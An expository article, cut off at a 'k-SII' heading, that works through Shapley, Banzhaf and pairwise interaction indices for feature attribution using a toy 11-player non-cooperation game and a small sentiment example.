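# Toy cooperative games with pairwise non-cooperation as tests of feature attribution

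## Coalition games as simplified models

Feature attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output for a given input by assigning a number to each feature of the input (a word in a sentence, say, or an applicant's income) to represent how much it contributed to the output. Nobody knows the correct numbers for a large trained model, so researchers sometimes check a method on a small invented game where they can work out every payoff by hand. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) compared several methods on a game in which 11 people work on a joint task, and each person adds to the payoff while each pair takes a little away. The comparison uses concepts from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what groups of players can earn together and how to divide the proceeds.

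### From a model to a game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function, v, which gives a payoff v(S) for every coalition S. A coalition is any set of players, including the empty set, whose payoff is zero by convention. To turn a prediction into a game, one treats each input feature as a player and lets v(S) be the model's output when the input keeps only the features in S. The missing features have to be replaced with something, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that two ways of replacing them can give different attribution scores for the same model and input.

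A game with d players has 2^d coalitions, so three features give 8 payoffs and eleven give 2,048. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around 20 features.

Suppose a model scores the sentiment of film reviews, and the input is "not very good". The outputs here are invented, but they roughly match what an English speaker would expect.

| Words kept | Output v(S) |
|---|---|
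| none | 0 |
| not | −10 |
| very | 0 |
| good | 40 |
| not, very | −10 |
| not, good | −40 |
| very, good | 60 |
| not, very, good | −32 |

### Marginal contributions, pair effects and Möbius coefficients

The marginal contribution of player i to coalition S is v(S with i) − v(S), the change in payoff when i joins S. The word "good" raises the payoff by 40 when it joins the empty coalition and by 60 when it joins "very". It lowers the payoff by 30 when it joins "not" and by 22 when it joins "not" and "very". A player's marginal contribution can therefore vary in both size and sign across coalitions.

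The simplest way to give each player a single score is to use only the last of these, the change from removing one feature from the full input. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) give a three-player game in *Dimensions of Power* where this shortcut fails. The payoff is 1 if the second or third player is alone, and 0 for every other coalition. Removing any one player from the full group leaves the payoff at 0, so all three players score zero even though the second and third plainly matter.

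For two players there is a corresponding quantity, the pair effect in context. Take a coalition T that contains neither i nor j. The pair effect of i and j in the context T is

v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T).

The pair effect measures how far the joint contribution of two players differs from the sum of their separate contributions. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) calls a positive value synergy and a negative value redundancy; zero means that the two contributions add. For "not" and "good" in the empty context, the pair effect is −40 + 10 − 40 + 0 = −70. With "very" already present, it is −32 + 10 − 60 + 0 = −82. For "not" and "very", the effect is 0 in the empty context and −12 once "good" is present, so whether these two words interact depends on which other words are present.

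The Möbius coefficient of a coalition is the part of its payoff that none of its smaller subsets accounts for. One can calculate the coefficients from the bottom up. A single player's coefficient is its payoff alone (given that the empty coalition earns nothing): −10 for "not", 0 for "very" and 40 for "good". For a pair, one subtracts the two single coefficients from the pair's payoff, which gives 0 for "not, very", −70 for "not, good" and 20 for "very, good". These are also the pair effects in the empty context. The six coefficients so far add up to −20, while the full review scores −32, so the coefficient of all three words together is −12. The general formula, for a coalition S, is

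a(S) = sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T),

where |S| is the number of players in S. Economists call the same quantity the Harsanyi dividend. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, describe it as the pure additive contribution of a group, the part that does not belong to any subgroup.

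A coalition's payoff is the sum of the coefficients of all its subsets. For "not, good" the sum is −10 + 40 − 70 = −40, as in the table. The pair effects above shift because the full review has a coefficient of −12, which is added to each pair's effect when the remaining word joins the context.

The unanimity game of a set R assigns 1 to every coalition that contains all of R and 0 to every other coalition. A model that multiplies two binary features is an example, since it outputs 1 only when both are present. Any game that assigns 0 to the empty coalition is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and the weights are the Möbius coefficients. The review game is −10 times the unanimity game of "not", plus 40 times that of "good", minus 70 times that of "not, good", and so on. If scores must add across games, the scores for unanimity games therefore determine the scores for all these games.

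However, the full list of Möbius coefficients is not much help as an explanation. It has as many entries as there are coalitions and only restates the payoffs in another form, so attribution methods compress it.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley's 1953 solution has the players join one at a time in a random order and credits each player with its marginal contribution when it joins. A player's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

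Three words have six joining orders. "Good" comes first in two of them and contributes 40 each time. It comes second after "not" in one order (−30) and second after "very" in another (60). In the remaining two it comes last and contributes −22. The total is 66, and the average is 11. The same calculation gives −49 for "not" and 6 for "very". In general, the Shapley value of player i is

sum over all coalitions S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

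where the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i.

Using the Möbius coefficients is quicker, because the Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the players in its group, as Fumagalli and colleagues note. "Good" gets all of its own 40, half of −70, half of 20 and a third of −12, which again adds up to 11.

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only scoring rule that satisfies four axioms:

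- Linearity: if the payoffs of one game are a weighted sum of the payoffs of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: if two players make the same marginal contribution to every coalition that contains neither of them, their scores are equal.
- Dummy: a player that never changes any payoff scores zero. (Some authors call this the null-player axiom and use "dummy" for a player that always adds the same fixed amount.)
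- Efficiency: the scores add up to the payoff of the full group minus that of the empty one.

Shapley's own list was shorter, with three axioms according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*. The first covers both efficiency and dummy by requiring that, if only the members of a set T affect payoffs, the scores within T add up to v(T).

The proof of uniqueness is short, and the rest of the subject depends on where it fails. It starts with the unanimity game of a set R. Players outside R never change a payoff, so by the dummy axiom they score zero. Players inside R are interchangeable, so by symmetry they score the same. The full group earns 1, so by efficiency each player in R scores 1/|R|. Linearity then extends these scores uniquely to every game, since every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games.

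### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value is the plain average of a player's marginal contributions over all coalitions of the other players, regardless of joining order, so each coalition has weight 1/2^(d−1). For "good", it is (40 − 30 + 60 − 22) / 4 = 12.

| Word | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| not | −49 | −48 |
| very | 6 | 7 |
| good | 11 | 12 |
| Total | −32 | −29 |

The Banzhaf scores add up to −29, although the full review scores −32. The Banzhaf value satisfies all four axioms except efficiency. The gap is small here, but it isn't always. Naudot and colleagues construct a three-player game in which the full group earns nothing and the Banzhaf scores still add up to 1/4.

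The Banzhaf value began as a measure of voting power. Shapley devised his value as a general rule for dividing a joint payoff, but it also has a voting version, the Shapley-Shubik index. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) compares the two voting measures. The Banzhaf index depends on the number of ways a voter can swing the result, while the Shapley-Shubik index depends on the number of orders of support in which the voter is pivotal. The two ways of counting diverge as the number of players grows. With 11 players, a player's contribution to the empty coalition has a weight of 1/11 in the Shapley value and 1/1,024 in the Banzhaf value. A peculiarity of a game that affects only very small coalitions will therefore be visible in Shapley scores but have almost no effect on Banzhaf scores.

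The Banzhaf value satisfies an axiom called 2-efficiency instead of efficiency. If two players merge into one, the merged player's value equals the sum of their separate values. Suppose "very good" becomes a single feature in the review. Its Banzhaf value is the average of 60 (alone) and −22 (after "not"), which is 19, the sum of the two words' separate Banzhaf values, 7 and 12. Its Shapley value is also 19, but the two words' separate Shapley values, 6 and 11, add up to 17. Someone who cares more about consistent treatment of phrases than about a correct total could reasonably prefer the Banzhaf value. Muschalik and colleagues report that the Shapley value is typically preferred in machine learning applications because it satisfies efficiency.

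According to *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026), any scoring rule that averages marginal contributions with fixed probability weights satisfies linearity and the dummy axiom. Symmetry also requires the weights to depend only on coalition size. Only the Shapley weights satisfy efficiency as well.

### Scoring pairs as well as players

A single score per feature does not show how that feature's effect depends on the others. "Good" has a Shapley value of 11, which does not show that the word is worth 40 alone or that "not" reverses its effect. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) use negation as one of their motivating cases in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. They argue that if no interaction appears between "not" and the word it modifies, the network needs fixing.

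An interaction index assigns scores to groups of players as well as to single players. Its maximum order is the size of the largest group it scores. At maximum order 2 it scores single players and pairs, which for 11 players means 11 + 55 = 66 scores. Muschalik and colleagues describe the maximum order as a range between two endpoints at which the Shapley-based indices that satisfy efficiency all agree. At order 1 these indices reduce to the Shapley value, and at order d, where d is the number of players, they return the Möbius coefficients. They differ only at the orders in between, where people want to use them because a list of single players and pairs is still short enough to read.

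The four axioms carry over to this setting with small changes. Efficiency, for instance, now requires the scores of all single players and all pairs to sum to the payoff of the full group minus that of the empty one. However, the axioms no longer determine a unique index. For example, an index that gives every player its Shapley value and every pair a score of zero, whatever the game, satisfies all four. It is linear and symmetric, assigns zero to dummy players, and has the right total, but it contains no information about interactions.

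Ruling out that particular index still leaves more than one possible. Suppose single players and pairs keep their own Möbius coefficients, so that the only open question in the review game is how to divide the −12 that belongs to all three words. At maximum order 2, a group of three has no score, so the −12 must be divided among the single words and pairs. By symmetry, each word gets the same share s of it, and each pair gets the same share q. Efficiency requires 3s + 3q = 1, which is one equation with two unknowns, whereas the proof for single players had one equation with one unknown.

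Published indices give different solutions. The Shapley-Taylor index of Dhamdhere and colleagues gives s = 0 and q = 1/3, while the Faith-Shap index of Tsai and colleagues gives s = −1/6 and q = 1/2.

| Scored group | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|
| not | −10 | −8 |
| very | 0 | 2 |
| good | 40 | 42 |
| not, very | −4 | −6 |
| not, good | −74 | −76 |
| very, good | 16 | 14 |
| Total | −32 | −32 |

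The two columns are close because the three-word coefficient is small. They could be far apart in a game with large coefficients on many big groups, and the four axioms would give no reason to prefer either column.

Each index therefore needs some further principle, and researchers have proposed several. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (1999), Roubens and Grabisch kept linearity, dummy and symmetry and added a recursive axiom that ties the scores of larger groups to those of smaller ones. The Shapley version of their index is not efficient once pairs count toward the total. Dhamdhere and colleagues restored efficiency and replaced the recursive axiom with another. The later n-Shapley values, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) recounts, keep the 1999 scores for the largest groups and adjust the smaller groups' scores to make the index efficient. Tsai and colleagues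 instead required the scores to fit the payoffs of all coalitions as closely as possible. The software library that Muschalik and colleagues released in 2024 can compute 18 interaction indices and related concepts.

The shared axioms do not settle which of these proposals is best, so the researchers who proposed them have tested them on small games where the right answer seems obvious. Dhamdhere and colleagues used a model with three binary features that adds 1 for each feature present and a further c when all three are. They expected a score of 1 for each feature and c/3 for each pair, and the Shapley-Taylor index gives these scores. The 1999 Shapley index gives each pair c/2. Adjusting the single-feature scores so that all the scores sum to the model's output then gives each feature 1 − c/6, which is negative for large c. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, but the scores would then sum to 3 + c/2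 instead of 3 + c.) Dhamdhere and colleagues count this against the older index, although their expectation that all of c should go to the pairs is very close to the axiom they had added. Tsai and colleagues argued in the same way from their 11-person game, in which the Shapley-Taylor index did badly.

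## The non-cooperation game and its single-player scores

Tsai and colleagues present the non-cooperation game as Example 1 in section 5.1 of their paper, and the journal version of 2023 has the same game as the 2022 preprint. In the story that goes with it, up to 11 people work on a task. Each person contributes one unit, the task needs at least two people, and any two people have a probability p of being non-cooperative. The payoff of a coalition S is

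v(S) = 0 if |S| is 0 or 1, and v(S) = |S| − p × |S|(|S| − 1)/2 otherwise,

where |S|(|S| − 1)/2 is the number of pairs in S. The formula makes sense as an average. If each pair falls out with probability p, and a falling-out costs one unit, then a group loses p per pair on average. (This holds even if one quarrel makes another more likely, because averages add.) Tsai and colleagues used p = 0.1 and p = 0.2. They expected a good method to give each person a score of about 1 and each pair a score of about −p.

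A fraud detector with 11 warning signs could behave in a similar way. It might ignore a single sign, then count each further sign at slightly less than its full value because the signs overlap. The game itself, however, has no underlying model. The documentation of nshap, a Python package for computing interaction indices, includes the game as a worked example (*Example 3*). Its payoff function takes a data point and a list of the players present, but the data point does not affect the result.

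### Payoffs by group size

The payoff depends only on how many people are in the coalition, so the 2,048 coalitions have just 12 payoffs, one for each size from 0 to 11. The people are therefore interchangeable, and any method that satisfies symmetry gives equal scores to all 11 people and equal scores to all 55 pairs.

| People in the group | Payoff, p = 0.1 | Added by the last to arrive | Payoff, p = 0.2 | Added by the last to arrive |
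|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | | 0 | |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 7 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 0.3 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| 11 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |

From the third person on, someone who joins n others adds 1 − pn, which is one unit of work minus p for each new pair. This is zero when n = 1/p, so the eleventh person adds nothing at p = 0.1, and the sixth adds nothing at p = 0.2. At p = 0.2, the best team therefore has five or six people, each person after the sixth lowers the total, and the full team earns zero.

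These exact zeros come from combining 11 players with these two values of p. At p = 0.15, the full team would earn 2.75 and the eleventh person would subtract 0.5. A zero score in this game can be a coincidence of the parameters, though readers could easily take it to mean "no effect".

Tsai and colleagues describe the payoff as having diminishing marginal utility, but this is true only from the second person on. The first person adds 0, and the second adds 1.9 or 1.8.

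### The quadratic part and the threshold

The game is easier to analyze as the sum of two simpler games. The quadratic part gives every coalition, including coalitions of one, |S| − p × |S|(|S| − 1)/2. The threshold part gives −1 to a coalition of exactly one person and 0 to every other coalition. A person alone therefore gets 1 − 1 = 0, as in the original game, and every other coalition gets its original payoff from the quadratic part alone.

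The threshold changes only 11 of the 2,048 payoffs, by one unit each. Without it, the game would match the story exactly, with each person adding 1 and each pair subtracting p.

All the scoring rules discussed here are linear, so one can score each part separately and add the results. This shows how much of any score comes from the people and pairs in the story, and how much from the rule about working alone.

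### Pair effects

For any two people i and j and any coalition T of other people, the pair effect in context is −p in the quadratic part. The two people's own units and their quarrels with the members of T cancel in the calculation, leaving only the loss between i and j.

The threshold part depends on how many others are present. With nobody else there, i and j each suffer the penalty of 1 when alone but not when together, so the threshold adds 2 to the pair effect. With one other person k present, k suffers the penalty until i or j joins. The second arrival has no penalty left to remove, so the threshold adds −1. With two or more others present, nobody is ever alone, and the threshold adds nothing.

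| Others present | Number of contexts | From the quadratic part | From the threshold | Pair effect | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | −p | 2 | 2 − p | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| one | 9 | −p | −1 | −1 − p | −1.1 | −1.2 |
| two or more | 502 | −p | 0 | −p | −0.1 | −0.2 |

The payoff table gives the same figures. For example, with one other person present and p = 0.1, the pair effect is 2.7 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 0 = −1.1.

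In 502 of the 512 contexts, the pair effect is −p, as in the story. In the other ten its magnitude is much larger (19 times p in the empty context when p = 0.1), and in the empty context its sign is also reversed. A method that averages pair effects can therefore give the same pair a negative, zero or positive score, depending on how much weight it puts on those ten contexts.

### Möbius coefficients

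The quadratic part's Möbius coefficients are 1 for each person, −p for each pair, and 0 for every larger group. Pelegrina, Kolpaczki and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Shapley Value Approximation Based on k-Additive Games*, call a game k-additive if it has no interactions among more than k players, so the quadratic part is 2-additive. Researchers like 2-additive games as approximations because a game with n players needs at most n(n + 1)/2 interaction values, a number that grows only polynomially with n.

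The threshold destroys this simplicity. The coefficients of the whole game follow from the bottom up:

- One person earns 0, so each single coefficient is 0.
- Two people earn 2 − p. Their single coefficients are 0, so the pair's coefficient is the entire payoff, 2 − p.
- Three people contain three pairs, whose coefficients add up to 6 − 3p. They actually earn 3 − 3p, so the coefficient of the triple is −3.
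- Four people contain six pairs (12 − 6p) and four triples (−12), which add up to −6p. They actually earn 4 − 6p, so their coefficient is 4.

The pattern continues with −5 for groups of five, 6 for groups of six, and so on up to −11 for the full team. This follows from the general formula. In the threshold part, the only subsets of S with a non-zero payoff are its |S| single members. Each has a payoff of −1 and enters the sum with the sign (−1)^(|S| − 1), so the coefficient of S is (−1)^|S| × |S|. The quadratic part adds 1 for single people and −p for pairs, which gives totals of 0, 2 − p, −3, 4, −5 and so on.

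These numbers describe the payoffs correctly, but they are a poor guide to the story behind the game. From them alone, a reader could conclude that every pair adds nearly 2 to the team's payoff, every trio then subtracts 3, and every group of four adds back 4. The absolute values of the coefficients for all groups of three or more sum to 11,143, but no coalition earns more than 5.5 because the coefficients nearly cancel. They are so large because Möbius coefficients build every payoff up from the smallest coalitions, which are where this game departs from its own simple rule.

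It also contradicts a remark in the journal version of the paper. Tsai and colleagues define the order of a value function as the size of the largest group with a non-zero Möbius coefficient, and write that the example value functions in section 5.1 have order 2. By that definition the non-cooperation game has order 11, since every group of two or more has a non-zero coefficient. Only the quadratic part has order 2. (The other example in the section, about a family that runs wind turbines, has a logarithm in its payoff and is not of order 2 either.)

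Tsai and colleagues make the remark while explaining that Faith-Shap is quick to calculate when the coefficients of all groups above some small size are zero. Someone who relied on it here and kept only the coefficients of single people and pairs would calculate that the full team earns 55 × 1.9 = 104.5 at p = 0.1, instead of 5.5. The published scores do not contain this error. When nshap calculates the scores from the payoff function with the threshold included, the results match them to the paper's printed precision.

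### One score per person

There are at least four reasonable ways to give each person a single number.

The simplest score is the payoff of a person alone, which is 0 for any value of p because the threshold removes the 1 that the quadratic part contributes.

The second score is the contribution of the last person to join, which is also the amount the full team would lose if one person left. In a game with d players it is 1 − p(d − 1), so with 11 players it is 0 at p = 0.1 and −1 at p = 0.2. It does not depend on the threshold. At p = 0.1 it is zero for people who clearly matter in smaller teams, the same defect it has in the three-player game of Naudot and colleagues.

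*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes a similar case in prediction. One variable influences a second, which influences a third, which influences the outcome. Dropping the first variable from the full set does not worsen predictions, because the model already has the third. But the first still improves predictions in coalitions that lack the third, so its Shapley value is not zero.

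In the non-cooperation game, the Shapley values must add up to the payoff of the full team, and all 11 must be equal, so each is v(11 people)/11. This gives 5.5/11 = 0.5 at p = 0.1 and 0/11 = 0 at p = 0.2. Averaging over joining orders gives the same result. Each person is equally likely to arrive in any of the 11 positions, so the Shapley value is the plain average of the 11 contributions in the payoff table.

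For d players the formula is 1 − p(d − 1)/2. This follows from the Möbius coefficients of the quadratic part, since each person keeps all of their own 1 and bears half of the loss in each of their d − 1 pairs. The score therefore depends on team size as well as on how the members behave. At p = 0.2, a person's Shapley value would be 0.5 in a team of six and 0 in a team of 11.

The threshold does not change the Shapley value. It lowers the first arrival's marginal contribution by 1 and raises the second's by 1, and each person is equally likely to arrive first or second. The Möbius coefficients show the same result. The threshold's coefficient for a group is plus or minus the group's size, so an equal split gives each member 1 or −1. Each person belongs to 512 groups of even size and 512 of odd size, so the shares cancel.

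The Banzhaf value differs slightly from the Shapley value. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the Shapley weight of a coalition of t other players as 1/(n × C(n − 1, t)), where n is the number of players and C(n − 1, t) is the number of coalitions of that size. In this 11-player game, the coalitions of each size therefore have a combined weight of 1/11. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, so coalitions of four, five or six other players, which are the most numerous, have 66% of the total weight.

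The choice of weights makes no difference to the quadratic part. A person's contribution there falls linearly with the number of others, so only the average number of others matters, and it is 5 under both sets of weights. Both values are therefore 1 − 5p. The choice does affect the threshold part, where a person adds −1 to the empty coalition and 1 to each of the ten coalitions of one other person. With equal weights, the value is (−1 + 10)/1,024 = 9/1,024, or about 0.009.

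| Score | From the quadratic part | From the threshold | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Last to join | 1 − 10p | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Shapley value | 1 − 5p | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | 1 − 5p | 9/1,024 | 0.509 | 0.009 |

nshap computes the Banzhaf values as 0.5088 and 0.0088, which agrees with this calculation. The 11 Banzhaf scores add up to about 0.1 more than the full team earns, so the failure of efficiency is slight here.

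In this game, the threshold's effects on a single player's Shapley value cancel, even though the Shapley value puts far more weight on very small coalitions. This happens because the two effects are equal and opposite, and the Shapley weights on the first and second positions are equal. The effects do not cancel in the same way in the scores for pairs.

The single-player scores are thus a weak test of a method. When all players are interchangeable, each player's Shapley value is the full team's payoff divided by the number of players, whatever smaller groups earn. In the non-cooperation game with 11 people and p = 0.1, each Shapley value is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if each person adds 0.5 and nobody quarrels, or if the team earns 5.5 when all 11 people are present and nothing otherwise. Someone who saw only the Shapley values could not tell these three games apart, even though the players interact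 differently in each.

### Why a score of zero does not mean no effect

At p = 0.2 every person has a Shapley value of 0. This is a fair enough way to divide the proceeds, since the full team earns nothing, but it is a badly incomplete description of what people do in the game. If one person leaves the full team, the payoff rises from 0 to 1. If five leave, it rises to 3.

Each person's score is zero because their gain equals their loss. Each person brings one unit of work and bears half of the loss in ten pairs, which is 10 × 0.2/2 = 1. Gains and losses also balance across the joining positions. A person who arrives second, third, fourth or fifth adds 1.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2 respectively, a total of 3. A person who arrives seventh or later subtracts between 0.2 and 1, and these losses also total 3. A person who arrives first or sixth adds nothing.

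The converse of the dummy axiom does not hold, so a player who scores zero may still change payoffs. Raskutti and colleagues make this point about Shapley values in general, since positive contributions to some coalitions can cancel negative contributions to others. They add that they are not claiming cancellation is common in practice. The non-cooperation game does not show how common it is either, because exact cancellation requires p to be exactly 2/(d − 1). However, a score close to zero would be almost as misleading. At p = 0.19, each person's Shapley value is 0.05, which is a gain of 1 minus a loss of 0.95.

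*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with higher stakes. An invented admissions model uses only an applicant's gender, g, and department, d, each coded as 1 or −1, and outputs g + d − 2gd. It admits applicants with a positive output, which happens only when g and d differ. If the two features are independent and average zero, the expected output is 0. For an applicant with g = 1 and d = 1, knowing only the gender raises the expected output to 1, and so does knowing only the department. Knowing both brings it back to 0, so the pair effect is −2. Each feature's Shapley value is its individual effect of 1 plus half the pair effect, which equals 0 even though gender affects who is admitted.

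The arithmetic is the same as at p = 0.2, but Kumar and colleagues' model has one strong interaction, while the non-cooperation game has many weak ones. Each pair loses only a fifth of what one person contributes, but each person is in ten pairs. With 101 players, a loss of 0.02 per pair would bring every Shapley value to zero. Checking that no single interaction is large therefore does not rule out this cancellation.

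Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a "Shapley residual" alongside each Shapley value. The residual is zero when a feature contributes the same amount to every coalition, and it grows as the contributions vary more. In the non-cooperation game, a person's contribution ranges from 1.8 to −1 at p = 0.2, so the residual is not zero, and a reader who saw it would know that a score of 0 does not mean the person never affects the outcome. Even with no quarrels (p = 0), the residual would not be zero, because the threshold alone makes a person's contribution depend on who else is there. A single player's residual therefore does not separate the effect of quarrels from that of the threshold.

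Scoring pairs as well as people is a more direct remedy, because a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.2 per pair can then appear as separate numbers. It is also the only way to distinguish the five indices that Tsai and colleagues compared in this game. At maximum order 1, three of the indices reduce to the Shapley value and the two Banzhaf-based indices reduce to the Banzhaf value, so the five methods produce only two different scores for each value of p, 0.009 apart.

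## Interaction scores from averaged pair effects

Any two people in the non-cooperation game have 512 pair effects, one for each context. The Shapley interaction index (SII), the Banzhaf interaction index, k-SII and the Shapley-Taylor index all turn these 512 numbers into one score by taking a weighted average:

score of i and j = sum over all coalitions T without i and j of w(|T|) × (pair effect of i and j in the context T).

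Roubens and Grabisch proved that any pair score satisfying linearity, dummy and symmetry has this form, with weights that depend only on the size of the context. These axioms do not determine the values of the weights. In the indices discussed here, the weights are positive and add up to 1 over all contexts.

The threshold adds 2 to the pair effect in the empty context and subtracts 1 when one other person is present. A pair's score in the non-cooperation game is therefore always −p, plus twice the weight on the empty context, minus the total weight on the nine contexts with one other person. k-SII uses SII's pair scores, so the four indices use only three sets of weights.

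| Others present | Contexts | SII and k-SII | Banzhaf | Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 10% | 0.2% | 18.2% |
| one | 9 | 10% | 1.8% | 16.4% |
| two or more | 502 | 80% | 98.0% | 65.5% |
| Added to −p by the threshold | | 0.1 | −0.014 | 0.2 |

### The Shapley interaction index

Guillermo Owen proposed the pair version of SII in 1972. According to Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it twenty years later, and Grabisch then extended it to larger groups. For a pair, the formula is

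SII(i, j) = sum over T of [|T|! (d − |T| − 2)! / (d − 1)!] × (pair effect in the context T).

Dhamdhere and colleagues describe a random process that produces these weights. Fuse i and j into one artificial player, put all the players in a random order, and take the pair effect in the context of whoever comes before the fused player. With 11 people there are ten players after the fusion, and the fused one is equally likely to be in any of the ten positions. Each context size from 0 to 9 therefore has a total weight of 1/10, and the pair score is

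−p + 2/10 − 1/10 = −p + 0.1.

For d players, the interaction score is −p + 1/(d − 1). With d = 11 and p = 0.2, the score is −0.1, which has the right sign but half the expected size. At p = 0.1 it is exactly 0, even though the game describes people who quarrel.

At p = 0.1, the pair effect is nonzero in every context, but its average is zero because contexts with no others, one other and two or more others contribute 0.19, −0.11 and −0.08. The threshold's net gain of 0.1 happens to equal the loss from a quarrel. Fujimoto and colleagues interpret a score of zero as the absence of simultaneous interaction "on average", which does not rule out large effects in individual contexts.

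The recursive axiom singles out SII. It requires the score of i and j to equal i's value in a game where j is always present, minus i's value in a game without j. Once the single-player values are fixed, the axiom determines every pair score, and then the scores of larger groups in turn. If the single-player values are Shapley values, the result is SII.

The axiom also gives a quick way to find the score, which is i's share when j is present minus i's share when j is absent. If j is always present, the other ten people share what the full team earns beyond j's own payoff of 0. At p = 0.1 that is 5.5, or 0.55 each. If j is absent, the ten share the payoff of a ten-person team, which is also 5.5, so i again gets 0.55 and the score is 0. At p = 0.2 the ten share 0 with j and 1 without, so the score is 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.

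This calculation uses only the payoffs of teams of one, ten and eleven, because when players are interchangeable, a pair's SII is the last arrival's contribution minus the first arrival's, divided by d − 1. In the non-cooperation game at p = 0.1, the first player adds nothing because of the threshold and the eleventh adds nothing because of the quarrels, so SII is zero.

Roubens and Grabisch reached the axiom through a second version, in which i and j merge into one player. The merged player should be worth more than the sum of i without j and j without i if cooperation is profitable, and less if it is harmful. The difference is the interaction between i and j. In the game at p = 0.1, the merged player has a Shapley value of 1.1, which equals 0.55 + 0.55. The two versions are equivalent given linearity, dummy and symmetry.

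Tsai and colleagues consider the recursive axiom less natural than the original Shapley axioms, and Fujimoto and colleagues call it "tailor-made". Fujimoto and colleagues keep the index but derive it from a different condition. They define a partnership as a group whose members have no effect on any payoff until all of them are present. Such a group behaves like one player, so they require its interaction score to equal the value of the single player that would replace it. This condition is easier to accept than the recursive axiom and leads to the same scores.

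Tsai and colleagues also object that SII is not efficient. At p = 0.2, the 11 single scores (the Shapley values) and the 55 pair scores add up to −5.5, although the full team earns 0. At p = 0.1 they add up to the correct 5.5, but only because the pair scores are zero. This objection seems weak to methodologists who want to measure cooperation rather than divide the payoff.

Roubens and Grabisch wanted to measure whether players gain by working together, and they write that the interaction of a single player has no meaning in itself. They use the player's value as the single-player score to complete the definition, and they don't require the single-player and pair scores to add up to any particular total.

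The zero at p = 0.1 is also defensible. SII compares i's average worth when j is always on the team with its average worth when j is always absent, and at p = 0.1 the two averages are equal. It would be a mistake to conclude that i and j never affect each other in individual teams.

### The Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf interaction index weights all contexts equally:

Banzhaf(i, j) = [1/2^(d−2)] × sum over T of (pair effect in the context T).

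With 11 people, the threshold's effects add up to 2 − 9 = −7, so the pair score is −p − 7/512. For d players it is −p − (d − 4)/2^(d−2). This gives −0.114 at p = 0.1 and −0.214 at p = 0.2, both close to the expected −p. (Tsai and colleagues print −0.113 and −0.213, apparently because they cut off the remaining digits instead of rounding.)

The recursive axiom also singles out this index if one starts from the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value. Roubens and Grabisch also derive the index without the recursive axiom, using generalized 2-efficiency. This condition requires that if players i and j merge, the merged player's interaction with a third player k equals the sum of i's and j's interactions with k.

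SII does not satisfy this condition. Suppose two of the 11 people in the non-cooperation game merge at p = 0.1. The Banzhaf score of the merged player and a third person is −0.227, the sum of the two separate scores. The corresponding SII is −0.2, although both separate SII scores were 0. The merged player counts as two people and so never falls below the threshold. The threshold then adds 1 to the pair effect in the empty context and −1 in contexts with one other person. SII weights these two context sizes equally, so the threshold's effects cancel and only the two quarrels remain. SII can therefore be zero or nonzero depending on whether someone treats a phrase as one feature or two.

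Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, defend the Banzhaf interaction index as the right choice for explaining models. They show that it is the only index that satisfies four conditions:

- Symmetry.
- Generalized 2-efficiency.
- A limit condition: the score of the group of all players equals its Möbius coefficient.
- Monotonicity: if a group's interaction is at least as large in every context in one game as in another, and larger in some context, its score must be larger too.

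For single players, the last condition, monotonicity, concerns marginal contributions and conflicts with the scores that Tsai and colleagues expected. A person contributes more at p = 0.1 than at p = 0.2 to every coalition except the empty one, where the contribution is 0 for both. Monotonicity therefore requires a higher single score at p = 0.1, but the expected score is about 1 at both values. Monotonicity is reasonable if a single score has to reflect a player's whole contribution, but not if pair scores are meant to account for part of it.

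The Banzhaf interaction index does not separate individual effects from pair effects. Its single scores are the Banzhaf values, 0.509 and 0.009, which already include half of the loss from each person's ten pairs. Tsai and colleagues object that at p = 0.2 a reader who sees 0.009 per person and −0.214 per pair would think that forming a team can only do harm, when every team of two to ten people earns something. They are right that the scores are misleading when read this way. Adding up all 66 scores counts the pair losses twice and gives −11.66 for a team that earns 0. The pair scores alone still describe well what happens between two people in most teams.

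### k-SII

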